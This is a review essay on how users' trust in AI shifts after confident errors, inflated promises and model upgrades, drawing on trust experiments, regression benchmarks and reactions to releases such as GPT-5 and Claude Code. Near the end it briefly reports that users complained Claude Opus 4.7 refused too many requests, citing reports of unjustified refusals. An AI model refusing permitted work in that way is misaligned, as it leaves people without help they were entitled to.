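*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) measured trust through small bets. Participants saw 60 questions one at a time, each with a simulated AI's answer and its stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned whether they were correct. The researchers invented the questions, so participants had to rely on the stated confidence.

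Normally the AI was right 70% of the time and its confidence was a good guide, ranging from 45% to 85% for right answers and from 20% to 55% for wrong ones. In one group, however, the AI got questions 11 to 15 all wrong, with at least 70% confidence each time. People in that group bet about 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in a group that never saw such errors. They also judged 78% of the AI's answers correctly, compared with 89% in the other group.

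In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confidently wrong answers:

| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgments up to question 40 | Correct judgments after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
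| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

A single confidently wrong answer had no significant effect on people's bets. Three or more lowered them, though five lowered them about as much as nine. People who had seen at least five errors later got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their bets hardly recovered.

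A simple tally helps judge whether that was too cautious. In the normal questions, every answer with a confidence above 55% was right. By question 15, someone in the five-error group would have seen about five such answers that were right and five that were wrong, so they had good reason to stop believing the confidence figure. By question 60, they would have seen about 29 right and five wrong, or 85% right, and someone going by that count would have raised their bets again. But the tally doesn't account for the errors coming in a row, and a person who has seen that happen once may reasonably suspect that it will happen again.

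People could win by betting that an answer was wrong, so a low bet shows that they were unsure how to read the AI, which is slightly different from distrusting its accuracy. Bets also fell, though by less, when the AI gave right answers with low confidence. In both cases, participants had learned a rule for using the AI and then found that it no longer worked.

This could easily happen after an upgrade. Users learn to associate certain signs, such as a precise citation or a firm tone, with good answers, and a new version may show the same signs in wrong answers. The experiment suggests they would lower their trust after a few such cases and be slow to restore it.

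Confidently wrong answers also lowered trust on other types of question. When those answers were all in maths or all in trivia, bets fell by about 0.9 cents on that type and about 0.5 cents on the other, where the AI had performed normally. A user who finds that a new version's tax answers are poor may therefore trust its code a little less too. This helps if the announcement inflated the user's expectations of both, but does harm if the code has improved.

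### Which errors come first, and which come last

Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, followed 201 people through three sessions in one week. In each session, participants twice had to find the one house out of 12 that met a set of requirements. They could ask a recommendation system for help and check its suggestion against the requirements. Its two suggestions in a session were either both right or both wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of the eight possible sequences of good and bad sessions.

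After a good session, a bad one with two wrong suggestions was enough to lower trust significantly. When the bad session came first, trust rose significantly after each of the two good sessions that followed.

Tolmeijer and colleagues also conclude that first impressions matter. Among people who had only one good session, those who had it first reported more trust, averaged across the week's three sessions, than those who had it last. Averaging weakens this evidence, because a good first session can raise all three ratings, while a good last session can raise only the final one.

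Even an ideal learner would produce this pattern. Suppose someone starts at 50% with an S of 2, then has one good session and two bad ones. If the good session comes first, their beliefs after the three sessions are 75%, 50% and 37.5%, an average of 54%. If it comes last, their beliefs are 25%, 17% and 37.5%, an average of 26%. The final belief is the same either way. Among people with two good sessions, the order made no significant difference to average trust.

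The figures on reliance are clearer evidence that a good start can mislead. Among people who had a bad second session and looked at a wrong suggestion, between 30% and 44% submitted it if their first session had been good, depending on the group and the task. If their first session had also been bad, between 0% and 20% did. Each percentage comes from fewer than 25 people, but all four for people with a good first session are higher than all four for people with a bad one. After three sessions of bad advice, most people had given up on the system. The share who looked at its suggestion fell from 54% for the first house of the week to 29% for the last.

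Other researchers have found that an error matters most when it comes last. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images with an AI's labels. Some played military operators looking for security risks, and others played moderators protecting children on social media. The AI made either no mistakes or one false alarm, which was serious or minor and came first, last or at a random point.

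Trust was lowest, at 2.72 on a scale from 1 to 5, when the AI made a serious mistake on the last image. It was 3.35 when the mistake on the last image was minor. Among the military operators, a serious final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. Among the moderators, the drop was 0.55 points and not significant. With only about 23 people in each condition, this difference between the groups is weak evidence that the setting mattered. When Freel and colleagues left out the people who saw no mistakes, the combined effect of severity and timing was also not significant.

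Participants rated their trust once, after the last image. People who saw the mistake at the start had seen 13 correct labels since then, while those who saw it at the end had only just seen it. The experiment can't show whether their low rating would have lasted through another 13 images. One participant thought the AI was bad after it got the first image wrong, then changed their mind as it got the rest right.

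A serious mistake can also be a good reason to rely on an AI less, even if it is weak evidence of how often the AI is wrong, because the severity of errors matters too. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." That person may have had an accurate idea of the error rate and learned how serious an error could be.

The results on order conflict less than they seem to. Someone who has just seen an error is likely to have it in mind when they rate the AI, which would explain Freel and colleagues' findings. Over hundreds of images or several days, people have time to form a settled view, and that view was slow to change in Holland and Neyedli's experiment.

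### Slow correction or sudden loss

Correction is slowest when errors are scattered among right answers and resemble errors the user has seen before. The user already knows that the AI sometimes fails, so one more failure barely changes their expectation. Gradual changes in accuracy are also easy to miss, and no particular moment prompts someone with a settled opinion to revise it.

Trust falls faster when an error breaks a rule the user relied on, as the confidently wrong answers did, or reveals a drawback they hadn't considered. A run of errors lowers trust more than a single error. Reliance can disappear even faster if the user has to choose between the AI and an alternative that seems almost as good.

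Even the largest drops in trust in these experiments were partial. People who saw five confidently wrong answers still bet about 5 of a possible 10 cents, and the operators who saw a serious final mistake didn't all give the lowest rating. The claim that a few errors destroy trust fits people's choices better than it fits their stated beliefs.

Outside the laboratory, however, a loss of trust may last longer. In most of these experiments, people kept seeing the AI's answers whether or not they used them. A customer who stops asking for tax advice sees no more tax answers, so they can't discover that the AI, or its next version, is better than they thought. Users who trust an AI too little can therefore stay wrong indefinitely, whereas those who trust it too much keep running into its errors.

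### Does a higher promise mean a steeper fall?

In the Beta-Bernoulli formula, a promise makes little difference to how far a user's expectation falls after an error, although many people expect disappointment to be worse after a grand promise. With an S of 10, one wrong answer lowers an expectation of 90% by about 8 points, to 82%, and an expectation of 70% by about 6 points, to 64%. The higher expectation falls slightly further but is still higher afterward. If the promise also made the user more certain, their expectation falls less.

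But users may treat a promise as something that is either true or false. Suppose a user gives a vendor's accuracy claim a 90% chance of being true, and expects 60% accuracy if it is false. Bayes' rule gives these results after one wrong answer:

| Accuracy the vendor promises | Expected accuracy before | Expected accuracy after one wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 81% |
| 99% | 95% | 67% |

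An AI that is right 99% of the time rarely makes mistakes, so one mistake is strong evidence that a vendor's promise of 99% accuracy was false. The user's expectation then falls much more steeply than it would have after a more modest promise, and ends up lower. This reaction is reasonable because the user has learned something about the vendor as well as the AI.

There is some evidence that expectations shape how people react to errors. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate how well six job applicants suited a post. An algorithm rated three of the applicants accurately and the other three 40% too low. After each applicant, participants said how much they trusted the algorithm and whether they had expected its rating.

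Trust averaged 2.97 out of 5 when the algorithm's ratings were accurate and 2.53 when they were inaccurate. In the statistical analysis, the unexpectedness of the ratings accounted for this whole difference. It accounted for a smaller share of the effect on behaviour, measured as the gap between the participant's rating and the algorithm's. That gap was about 12 points larger for inaccurate ratings, and unexpectedness explained about 5 of those points.

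Hunsicker and colleagues measured how surprised people were but did not vary it. They asked about surprise and trust on the same page, so each answer may have influenced the other. They also made surprise the central link in their analysis only after registering a different plan. Because participants could read the applicants' CVs, a rating probably surprised them when it clashed with their own opinion. Nobody had promised them that the algorithm was accurate, and the researchers didn't ask beforehand what they expected of it.

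*Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations* (2025) reports a related result from an experiment on spotting faked media. People's willingness to agree with an AI's advice depended on their trust in it, which changed over time and depended on how capable they expected the AI to be. This supports the idea that expectations affect trust, but it doesn't show what happens after a vendor has raised them.

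The speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues come closest to testing this. Once participants had seen the model score only 55%, their trust did not differ significantly according to whether they had first read that its accuracy was 60% or 90%. If the 90% group began with more trust, it must have lost more, but there was no clear sign that it ended up with less than the 60% group. This looks more like the higher figure losing its effect than like a backlash.

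A promise of 90% leaves room for errors, though, and the steep fall in the table comes from a promise of near perfection. Most figures in release posts are much lower. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.6% on Terminal-Bench Science, which means it failed about one task in three, so a scientist who has read that figure has little reason to feel misled by a single mistake. A reader who remembers only that OpenAI called it the world's most intelligent model may take the same mistake as proof that the claim was empty.

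## How can a better model lead to worse decisions?

A user can end up worse off after an upgrade even if the new version is more accurate. In the earlier example, the user who raised their expectations for both coding and tax lost time by giving version 2 tax questions, which it couldn't answer well enough. Users can also end up worse off if they keep trusting the AI on tasks where the old version was reliable and the new one isn't.

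### When people choose the questions

Benchmark questions are fixed, but in ordinary use people choose what to ask, partly according to what they think the model can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, therefore distinguish two kinds of accuracy:

accuracy on a fixed set = sum of p(x) × t(x)

accuracy in use = sum of h(x) × t(x)

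Here t(x) is 1 if the model answers question x correctly and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the question's share of the fixed set, and h(x) is its share of what people actually ask. If an upgrade corrects some wrong answers and breaks no right ones, accuracy on the fixed set can't fall, because p(x) stays the same, but accuracy in use can, because h(x) depends on what people believe about the model.

Vafa and colleagues give an example with two models. The first answers every arithmetic question correctly and nothing else. The second dominates the first, meaning it gets everything right that the first does, and it also answers every question on multivariable calculus correctly, but none on single-variable calculus. Someone who recognises the weaker model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and gets no wrong answers. But someone who sees the stronger model solve multivariable calculus may assume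 it can do all of maths, and if they ask equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

Whether that person would have been better off with the weaker model depends on how long an error takes to fix. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind, and a calculus question takes 12 minutes by hand. Accepting the answers to all 200 calculus questions saves 40 hours, but 100 of the answers are wrong. The user still saves time overall if each error takes less than 24 minutes to fix, but loses 60 hours if each takes an hour.

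Vafa and colleagues also prove that if one model dominates another and neither gets everything right or everything wrong, some choice of questions for each model makes the weaker one more accurate in use. The proof doesn't show that people would make those choices. Whether they would depends on what they infer from the answers they see, which Vafa and colleagues call the human generalization function.

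### What people infer from one answer

To measure this function, they collected 18,972 judgments in an online survey. For each judgment, a respondent estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and then revised the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks and covered subjects from law and literature to logical puzzles.

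When the researchers paired questions at random, most pairs didn't change people's estimates. So they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would, and showed respondents more of those. Given one new pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT correctly identified which was which 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

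Some of these inferences were reasonable but wrong. People who saw a model answer an economics problem correctly became more confident that it would get a basic sum right, but Llama 2 70B, a model from Meta, got the economics right and the sum wrong. It also correctly tracked who was playing where in one football puzzle but failed on an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues then scored eight models on how well people's expectations, as BERT predicted them, matched what each model could do. The score, from 0 to 1, is higher when people are confident about questions the model gets right and doubtful about questions it gets wrong. Wrong answers count for more when mistakes are more serious. GPT-4 scored best (0.569) for someone willing to use a model at 50% confidence, but worst (0.379) for someone who needs 99% confidence. At that higher threshold, the much smaller Alpaca 7B scored best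 (0.392). The researchers conclude that larger models can do worse when mistakes are serious, because people become too confident in them.

The scores don't fully support that conclusion. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. By that measure, people gave those questions a little over a 60% chance of a right answer for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The formula also divides by the weighted number of answers, so making fewer mistakes barely raises a model's score. Suppose a small model gets 60 questions in 100 wrong and a large one gets 30 wrong, and people use the small model on 61% of the questions it gets wrong and the large one on 62%. They would accept about 37 wrong answers from the small model and 19 from the large one, yet the large one would score lower. The gap of 0.013 between Alpaca and GPT-4 is also based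 on only 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it could be due to chance.

The survey is better evidence that people generalize predictably, and sometimes wrongly, than that stronger models mislead them more. It also tested models that are now long out of date. Later experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux and by Biswas and colleagues confirm that people extend their expectations from one question or task to others, but didn't compare stronger models with weaker ones. The survey's respondents judged unnamed models after seeing one answer, so we don't know what they would have done after reading that a vendor had released a better version.

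### Habits learned from the old version

An upgrade can also do harm when users keep using the AI for the same tasks. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, proposed judging an update by whether it is compatible with what users have learned from experience. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, a shorter paper by the same team, illustrates the problem with a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes new mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know about these mistakes and may act on them.

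Bansal and colleagues call an update locally compatible with a user's beliefs if the new version is right wherever the user trusted the AI and the old version was right. It is globally compatible if the new version gets right everything that the old one did. Few updates manage that, so they also define a score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

A compatibility score of 100% is the same as dominance in Vafa and colleagues' framework. The calculus example could therefore describe a perfectly compatible update that still leaves the user worse off, because compatibility protects people who keep their old habits but not those who hand over new tasks.

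Suppose a user gives both versions the same 1,000 cases. The old version gets 900 right. The new version fixes 80 of the old errors and adds 50 new ones, so it gets 930 right. Compatibility is 850 ÷ 900, or 94.4%. If users catch every error in the cases they check, this is how many errors get past them:

| What the user checks | Errors let through, old version | Errors let through, new version |
|---|---|---|
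| Nothing | 100 | 70 |
| A random half of the cases | 50 | 35 |
| Only the 100 cases the old version got wrong | 0 | 50 |

Only the user who had learned exactly where the old version failed does worse. They still catch the 20 old errors that remain, but miss the 50 new ones, which are all in cases they have stopped checking.

Nobody knows an AI's errors that precisely, but partial knowledge can be enough to cause the problem. Suppose a user checks 200 cases that used to include 80 of the old version's 100 errors. If the changes are spread evenly, this user now misses about 47 errors instead of 20. Among users who check 200 cases, the upgrade hurts those who used to catch more than about 48 of the old errors and helps those who caught fewer.

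In this example, the compatibility of 94.4% is only slightly higher than it would be if the two versions' errors were unrelated. In that case, the new version would be right on 93% of the cases the old version got right, because 93% is its overall accuracy.

### A game with a changing assistant

Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of compatibility in a web game. Workers hired online judged whether objects were defective, with help from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's recommendation or have the game compute the correct answer. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, while having the game compute the answer earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so always accepting its recommendation also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for instance on blue squares.

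Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. One group received a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares. Another received an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The compatible update improved workers' scores. Workers who received the incompatible update did worse than those whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors. Their scores later stabilized.

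The payments help explain why. Over 75 rounds, someone who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn $2.40 at 80% accuracy and $2.55 at 85%. The upgrade could therefore add only 15 cents, while accepting a single wrong answer costs 16 cents. If all of Marvin's new errors fell on objects that workers had learned to trust, a worker who kept the old habits would earn 0.2 cents a round instead of 3.2.

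The incompatible update would have done less damage if the penalty for mistakes had been smaller. Marvin's failures also followed a simple rule that people could learn within a few dozen rounds, and a language model's failures rarely do. Bansal and colleagues compared different updates, not different messages about them, so the game can't show whether an announcement makes people more or less careful.

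### How much do recent updates break?

To find out how often real updates cause regressions, Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, put 900 benchmark questions to three successive OpenAI models. The last of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. They asked each model every question 50 times, because a language model can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time. They counted a question as reliably better or worse if the share of right answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant:

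| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in total score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH (olympiad maths) | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench (following instructions) | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | –4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
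| | IFBench | –3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, the newer version did worse on some questions, even where its total score rose. Sampling chance doesn't explain these declines, because Xu and Wu's method found no reliable changes when they shuffled the answers between versions at random. But they chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied, and left out well-known ones where the models were nearly always right or always wrong, so declines could be much rarer in everyday work.

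Almost all of the drop on IFBench came from formatting. When the scoring ignored small differences in layout, the drop from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol shrank from 3.9 points to 0.04. A person reading the answers might not notice these differences, but a program that expects an exact format would fail.

A user who tries an old question once on a new version can easily draw the wrong conclusion. Xu and Wu randomly picked one answer per question from each model and found 175 cases, across all their comparisons, where the answer went from right to wrong. Only 87 of these were on questions where performance had reliably declined. There were 202 such questions in total, so checking a single answer missed more than half of them.

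Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show larger losses. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of several small models. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored higher than Qwen2.5 on all six benchmarks. Compatibility was 97% on school maths, 95% on harder maths, 88% and 86% on two coding tests, 71% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and 58% on a very hard science test. Some of the losses on the multiple-choice tests were probably lucky guesses that Qwen3 didn't repeat, since Qwen2.5 got only about 42% of MMLU-Pro right and the researchers made both versions answer without reasoning first.

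In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each to reduce the role of luck. By the paper's main count, Llama 3.1 did reliably worse than Llama 3 on about 10% of questions, though other figures in the paper put that share at 13.5%. Qwen3 did reliably worse than Qwen2.5 on about 13%. Overall scores still rose, by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. Shuffling the version labels produced at least as many declines for Qwen as the real comparison did. But the median reliable change for Qwen was 90 percentage points, which is far too large to be luck in ten tries.

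These changes varied by subject. Llama 3.1 improved in economics, law and psychology but declined in physics, while Qwen3 improved in economics, physics and psychology but declined in law. A physicist who moved to Llama 3.1 because of its higher total would have got a worse model for physics.

Users also adapt their instructions to the current version of a model, often refining them until it does what they want. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, gave models from four families unchanged instructions for grading how well passages answer a search query. On one set of passages, whether GPT-5 mini did better than GPT-4o mini depended on the instructions. Exact agreement with human graders fell from 56% to 36% with one set of instructions but rose from 39% to 45% with another.

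A new version can also fail at something that looks easy. *ContractBench* (2026) includes a task in which an AI agent has to wait because a web service limits its requests. GPT-4o passed 80% of the time, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never passed because they kept retrying until they had used up their quota. Regressions can affect how a model behaves as well as whether its answers are correct. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) reports that GPT-5 became much less restrained in giving advice, though its overall score did not show this, and that GPT-5.4 largely reversed the change.

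### Which regressions catch users out

These rates measure how often new errors appear, but not how many of them users miss. Users who never learned where the old version failed have no habits that an update could disrupt, and they benefit from its higher overall accuracy. Users are most at risk when they trust the AI on a recognisable kind of case, as the doctor did, and the new version fails on that kind.

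Users could learn how the changes vary by subject, but in Cacioli's data subject matter explained only a small part of them. Users might also check the answers that the AI seems unsure of, but Sheng and Lu's results suggest that this would protect them on only some tasks. They compared pairs of questions that the old version had got right, where the new version got one right and the other wrong. On MMLU-Pro, in 74% to 84% of pairs, depending on the update, the old version had been less confident about the question that the new version got wrong. On one of the coding tests, the range was 44% to 64%, close to the 50% expected by chance. A programmer who checked only the code that the old version was unsure about would miss many of the new errors.

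### Training a model to keep its right answers

Developers can reduce regressions by changing how they train the new version. Ordinary training penalises every error without regard to what the old version did. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for errors on cases the old version had got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty on cases the old version got right

A larger λ (lambda) gives compatibility more weight. Bansal and colleagues tested this on simple models that predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. For each, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. Without the extra penalty, compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%, although the new versions were better overall. With the penalty, they could raise compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, but raising it further made the new models noticeably less accurate.

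Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, developed a method for language models. They started with a new version that they had already trained for a particular task, and trained it further on the same examples. Where it predicted the next piece of text correctly, they kept it close to the ordinary new version. Where it was wrong, they pulled it towards the old version's predictions. The results varied widely. In this table, regressions are a share of all questions, not only of those the old version got right:

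| Update | Test | Accuracy, ordinary / MUSCLE | Regressions, ordinary / MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to Llama 2 | HellaSwag (language understanding) | 72.9% / 79.5% | 10.3% / 6.1% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | GSM8K (school maths) | 48.2% / 50.7% | 5.9% / 4.2% |
| Phi 1.5 to Phi 2 | HellaSwag | 78.0% / 77.9% | 3.1% / 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to Phi 1.5 | GSM8K | 30.0% / 27.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% |

The method worked best when the two versions were about equally accurate. In those cases, it cut regressions by up to 40% and also raised accuracy, perhaps because the final model combined knowledge from both versions. When the old version was very weak, copying it did harm. Phi 1 got only 3.4% of the maths questions right, and copying it lowered the new version's accuracy by three points while preventing almost no regressions.

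Echterhoff and colleagues used small models and trained a separate add-on for each task. This approach suits a company that adapts an open-weight model for one purpose better than a vendor whose customers use one model for many tasks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes another method, for image classifiers, that keeps accuracy competitive but requires developers to train an additional model. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), Martinez, Gal and colleagues point out that an update can improve an AI overall but make it worse for individual users, and they propose tailoring the trade-off to each user.

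Developers can also leave the new version as it is and send some requests back to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the 10% of requests that seemed most likely to be regressions. Across three updates, each on a different benchmark, this repaired 27% to 31% of the regressions. But the old version also failed on some requests that the new one would have got right, so total accuracy changed by –0.3, 0 and +1.8 points. Sheng and Lu chose the warning signs used to pick these requests after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose them in advance would probably do less well. The approach also works only while the old version is still running, and Xu and Wu note that vendors of commercial models retire old versions on a published schedule.

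## How have users reacted to real releases?

When a vendor releases a model, it often changes the price, the usage limits or which older models are available on the same day, and users react to all of it at once. Real releases are therefore harder to interpret than experiments, but they show what people do when a product they already depend on changes.

### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

OpenAI added GPT-5 to ChatGPT on August 7, 2025. The company described it as its "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" (Sternlicht, 2025, *Here’s everything in GPT-5 that’s new and different*). Chief executive Sam Altman likened it to "a legitimate PhD-level expert in anything", according to Gizmodo.

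OpenAI also said that GPT-5 produces fewer hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. TechInformed quotes a claim of "six times fewer" on complex, open-ended questions. The model's technical report gave a smaller improvement, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025). In that comparison, GPT-5 made incorrect claims 9.6% of the time, down from 12.9% for GPT-4o, the previous default model in ChatGPT. That is a cut of about a quarter, so two people who read about the same launch could have come away with very different expectations.

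The complaints began within a day, and few users could have noticed a gain of 3.3 points themselves. They would have had to check about 1,400 claims from each model, according to the earlier formula for comparing two versions.

Many complaints about GPT-5 had little to do with accuracy. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes users who had lost a model they had built their work around. ChatGPT had also started choosing automatically between versions of GPT-5, based on how hard a question seemed. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, reports that Altman admitted this switcher had broken and that "the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". Some people who judged GPT-5 that weekend may have seen answers from a weaker model.

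Others expected too much for reasons beyond the launch claims. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #61* points out that GPT-5 disappointed people who wanted another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. OpenAI had released many of the improvements separately between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so regular users already had them.

By Saturday, two days after the launch, Altman had said that Plus subscribers could go back to GPT-4o. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over GPT-5 Rollout, Brings Back GPT-4o for Unhappy Users* quotes Altman as saying that suddenly removing models people depended on "was a mistake", and adds that OpenAI promised to show more clearly which model was answering.

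Some users continued to campaign for GPT-4o under the hashtag #Keep4o. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 of their posts. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. The users who depended on it had spent time learning its quirks and refining their instructions, and the switch made that effort worthless even if GPT-5 was more accurate on average.

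Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, called the episode "a product and trust crisis". Much of the lost trust seems to have been in the company. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, a larger 2026 study of the campaign, sorted about 57,000 posts by theme and found that roughly 15% were about OpenAI's behavior and a similar share about people's experiences with GPT-4o. Someone who resents a vendor for removing a model may still accept the new model's answers.

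Users could also be wrong about what had changed. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint with clinical assessments of several generations of GPT models and concluded that something other than empathy had changed.

Both studies of #Keep4o collected posts from people who wanted the old model back, so they help to explain the objections but can't show how common those objections were or whether anyone accepted fewer of GPT-5's answers. A count of the subscribers who returned to GPT-4o would be better evidence, though it would mix people who doubted GPT-5's accuracy with people who missed GPT-4o's manner. Altman said OpenAI would watch usage while deciding how long to keep the old model, and told Reddit users that the company wanted "more data on the tradeoffs", according to VentureBeat.

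### Reddit before and after a release

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, compared many releases in the same way. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums about AI, written between October 2022 and December 2025. A language model classified posts that mentioned a single AI model as positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers compared each company's posts before and after a release:

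| Release | Change in share of positive posts | Change in share of negative posts | What posts discussed more afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 points | –10.5 points | Coding and automation |
| GPT-5 | –3.5 | +10.3 | Removed models, forced upgrade, worse performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, outages, Grok's personality |
| DeepSeek R1 | –8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime, censorship |

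DeepSeek R1 did worst by this measure, although many posters admired its technical ability and its price. So many people tried it that the service kept failing. The analysis covered 119 posts from before the release and 2,253 from after it. Most of the later posts probably came from people who had not discussed DeepSeek before, so the drop in sentiment doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

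Claude 4's good reception has a similar complication, because Anthropic made Claude Code, its tool for programming with Claude, generally available at the same time. Claude Code came up in 64 of 100 sampled posts on topics that grew after the release, compared with 13 of 100 on topics that faded. People may have been praising the tool as much as the model inside it. Complaints about the previous version were also unusually common just before the release, so users' opinions had plenty of room to improve.

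The release of GPT-4o in May 2024 is the clearest case of an announcement that raised expectations too far. OpenAI had demonstrated a model that could talk in real time, see through a camera and produce images, but many users couldn't do these things at launch. The share of posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 percentage points, the largest change Rahimzadeh and colleagues found in any topic. Most of these posters wanted to know when they would get the missing features and weren't complaining about the model's written answers. Users discover that a feature is missing the first time they try to use it, but they may not notice that an accuracy figure was exaggerated even after hundreds of answers.

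After OpenAI released GPT-5.1, angry posts about GPT-5 became less common. Rahimzadeh and colleagues call this a partial recovery because users expressed more relief than enthusiasm. The new model may have been better, but other changes could also explain the drop in angry posts. Users had had months to calm down, and paying users had regained access to GPT-4o.

Over the longer run, sentiment did not follow model quality. OpenAI's models improved greatly between late 2022 and late 2025, but the share of negative posts about them rose from 27% to 46%. Anthropic's models also improved, and their share of negative posts fell from 49% to 27% between late 2023 and late 2025. Rahimzadeh and colleagues warn that Reddit users are probably more technical than most users and quicker to adopt new products. Positive posts are also only a loose measure of trust, since people can praise a model's speed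 or price while checking everything it writes.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, although Anthropic had not announced a new model that would explain the change. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies.

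On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The company had changed how much the model reasoned by default, told it to give shorter answers, and introduced a bug in how the software stored earlier reasoning. Willison (2026), in *24th April 2026*, highlights the bug. From March 26, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive.

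Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API were not affected. Claude Code users who concluded that the model had got worse were therefore wrong about the cause, but right to rely on the product less. Users need to predict the accuracy of the whole product, which can change while the model's name stays the same.

The complaints alone would have been weak evidence of a fault, because people often report a change where there is none, as they did in Mohanty and colleagues' face-recognition experiment. The Claude Code reports also seemed to contradict one another. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms. The company needed its own records to connect the reports.

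Anthropic had fixed all three problems by April 20. One user quoted by Fortune appreciated the explanation but still doubted that the company had dealt with every issue. Neither the news reports nor Anthropic's summary gives the number of users who left or the number of extra mistakes the faulty versions made, so it isn't possible to tell whether users overreacted.

### Complaints about newer Claude models

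Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16, in the middle of those problems. *Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) says users reported that it was worse than its predecessor and refused too many requests. Claude Code users filed a record 35 reports of unjustified refusals that month, but 35 is a small number for a product with so many users, and the month includes two weeks before Opus 4.7 was released. Anthropic dates its final Claude Code fix to four days after the launch, so some early users may have been judging the faulty software rather than the new model.

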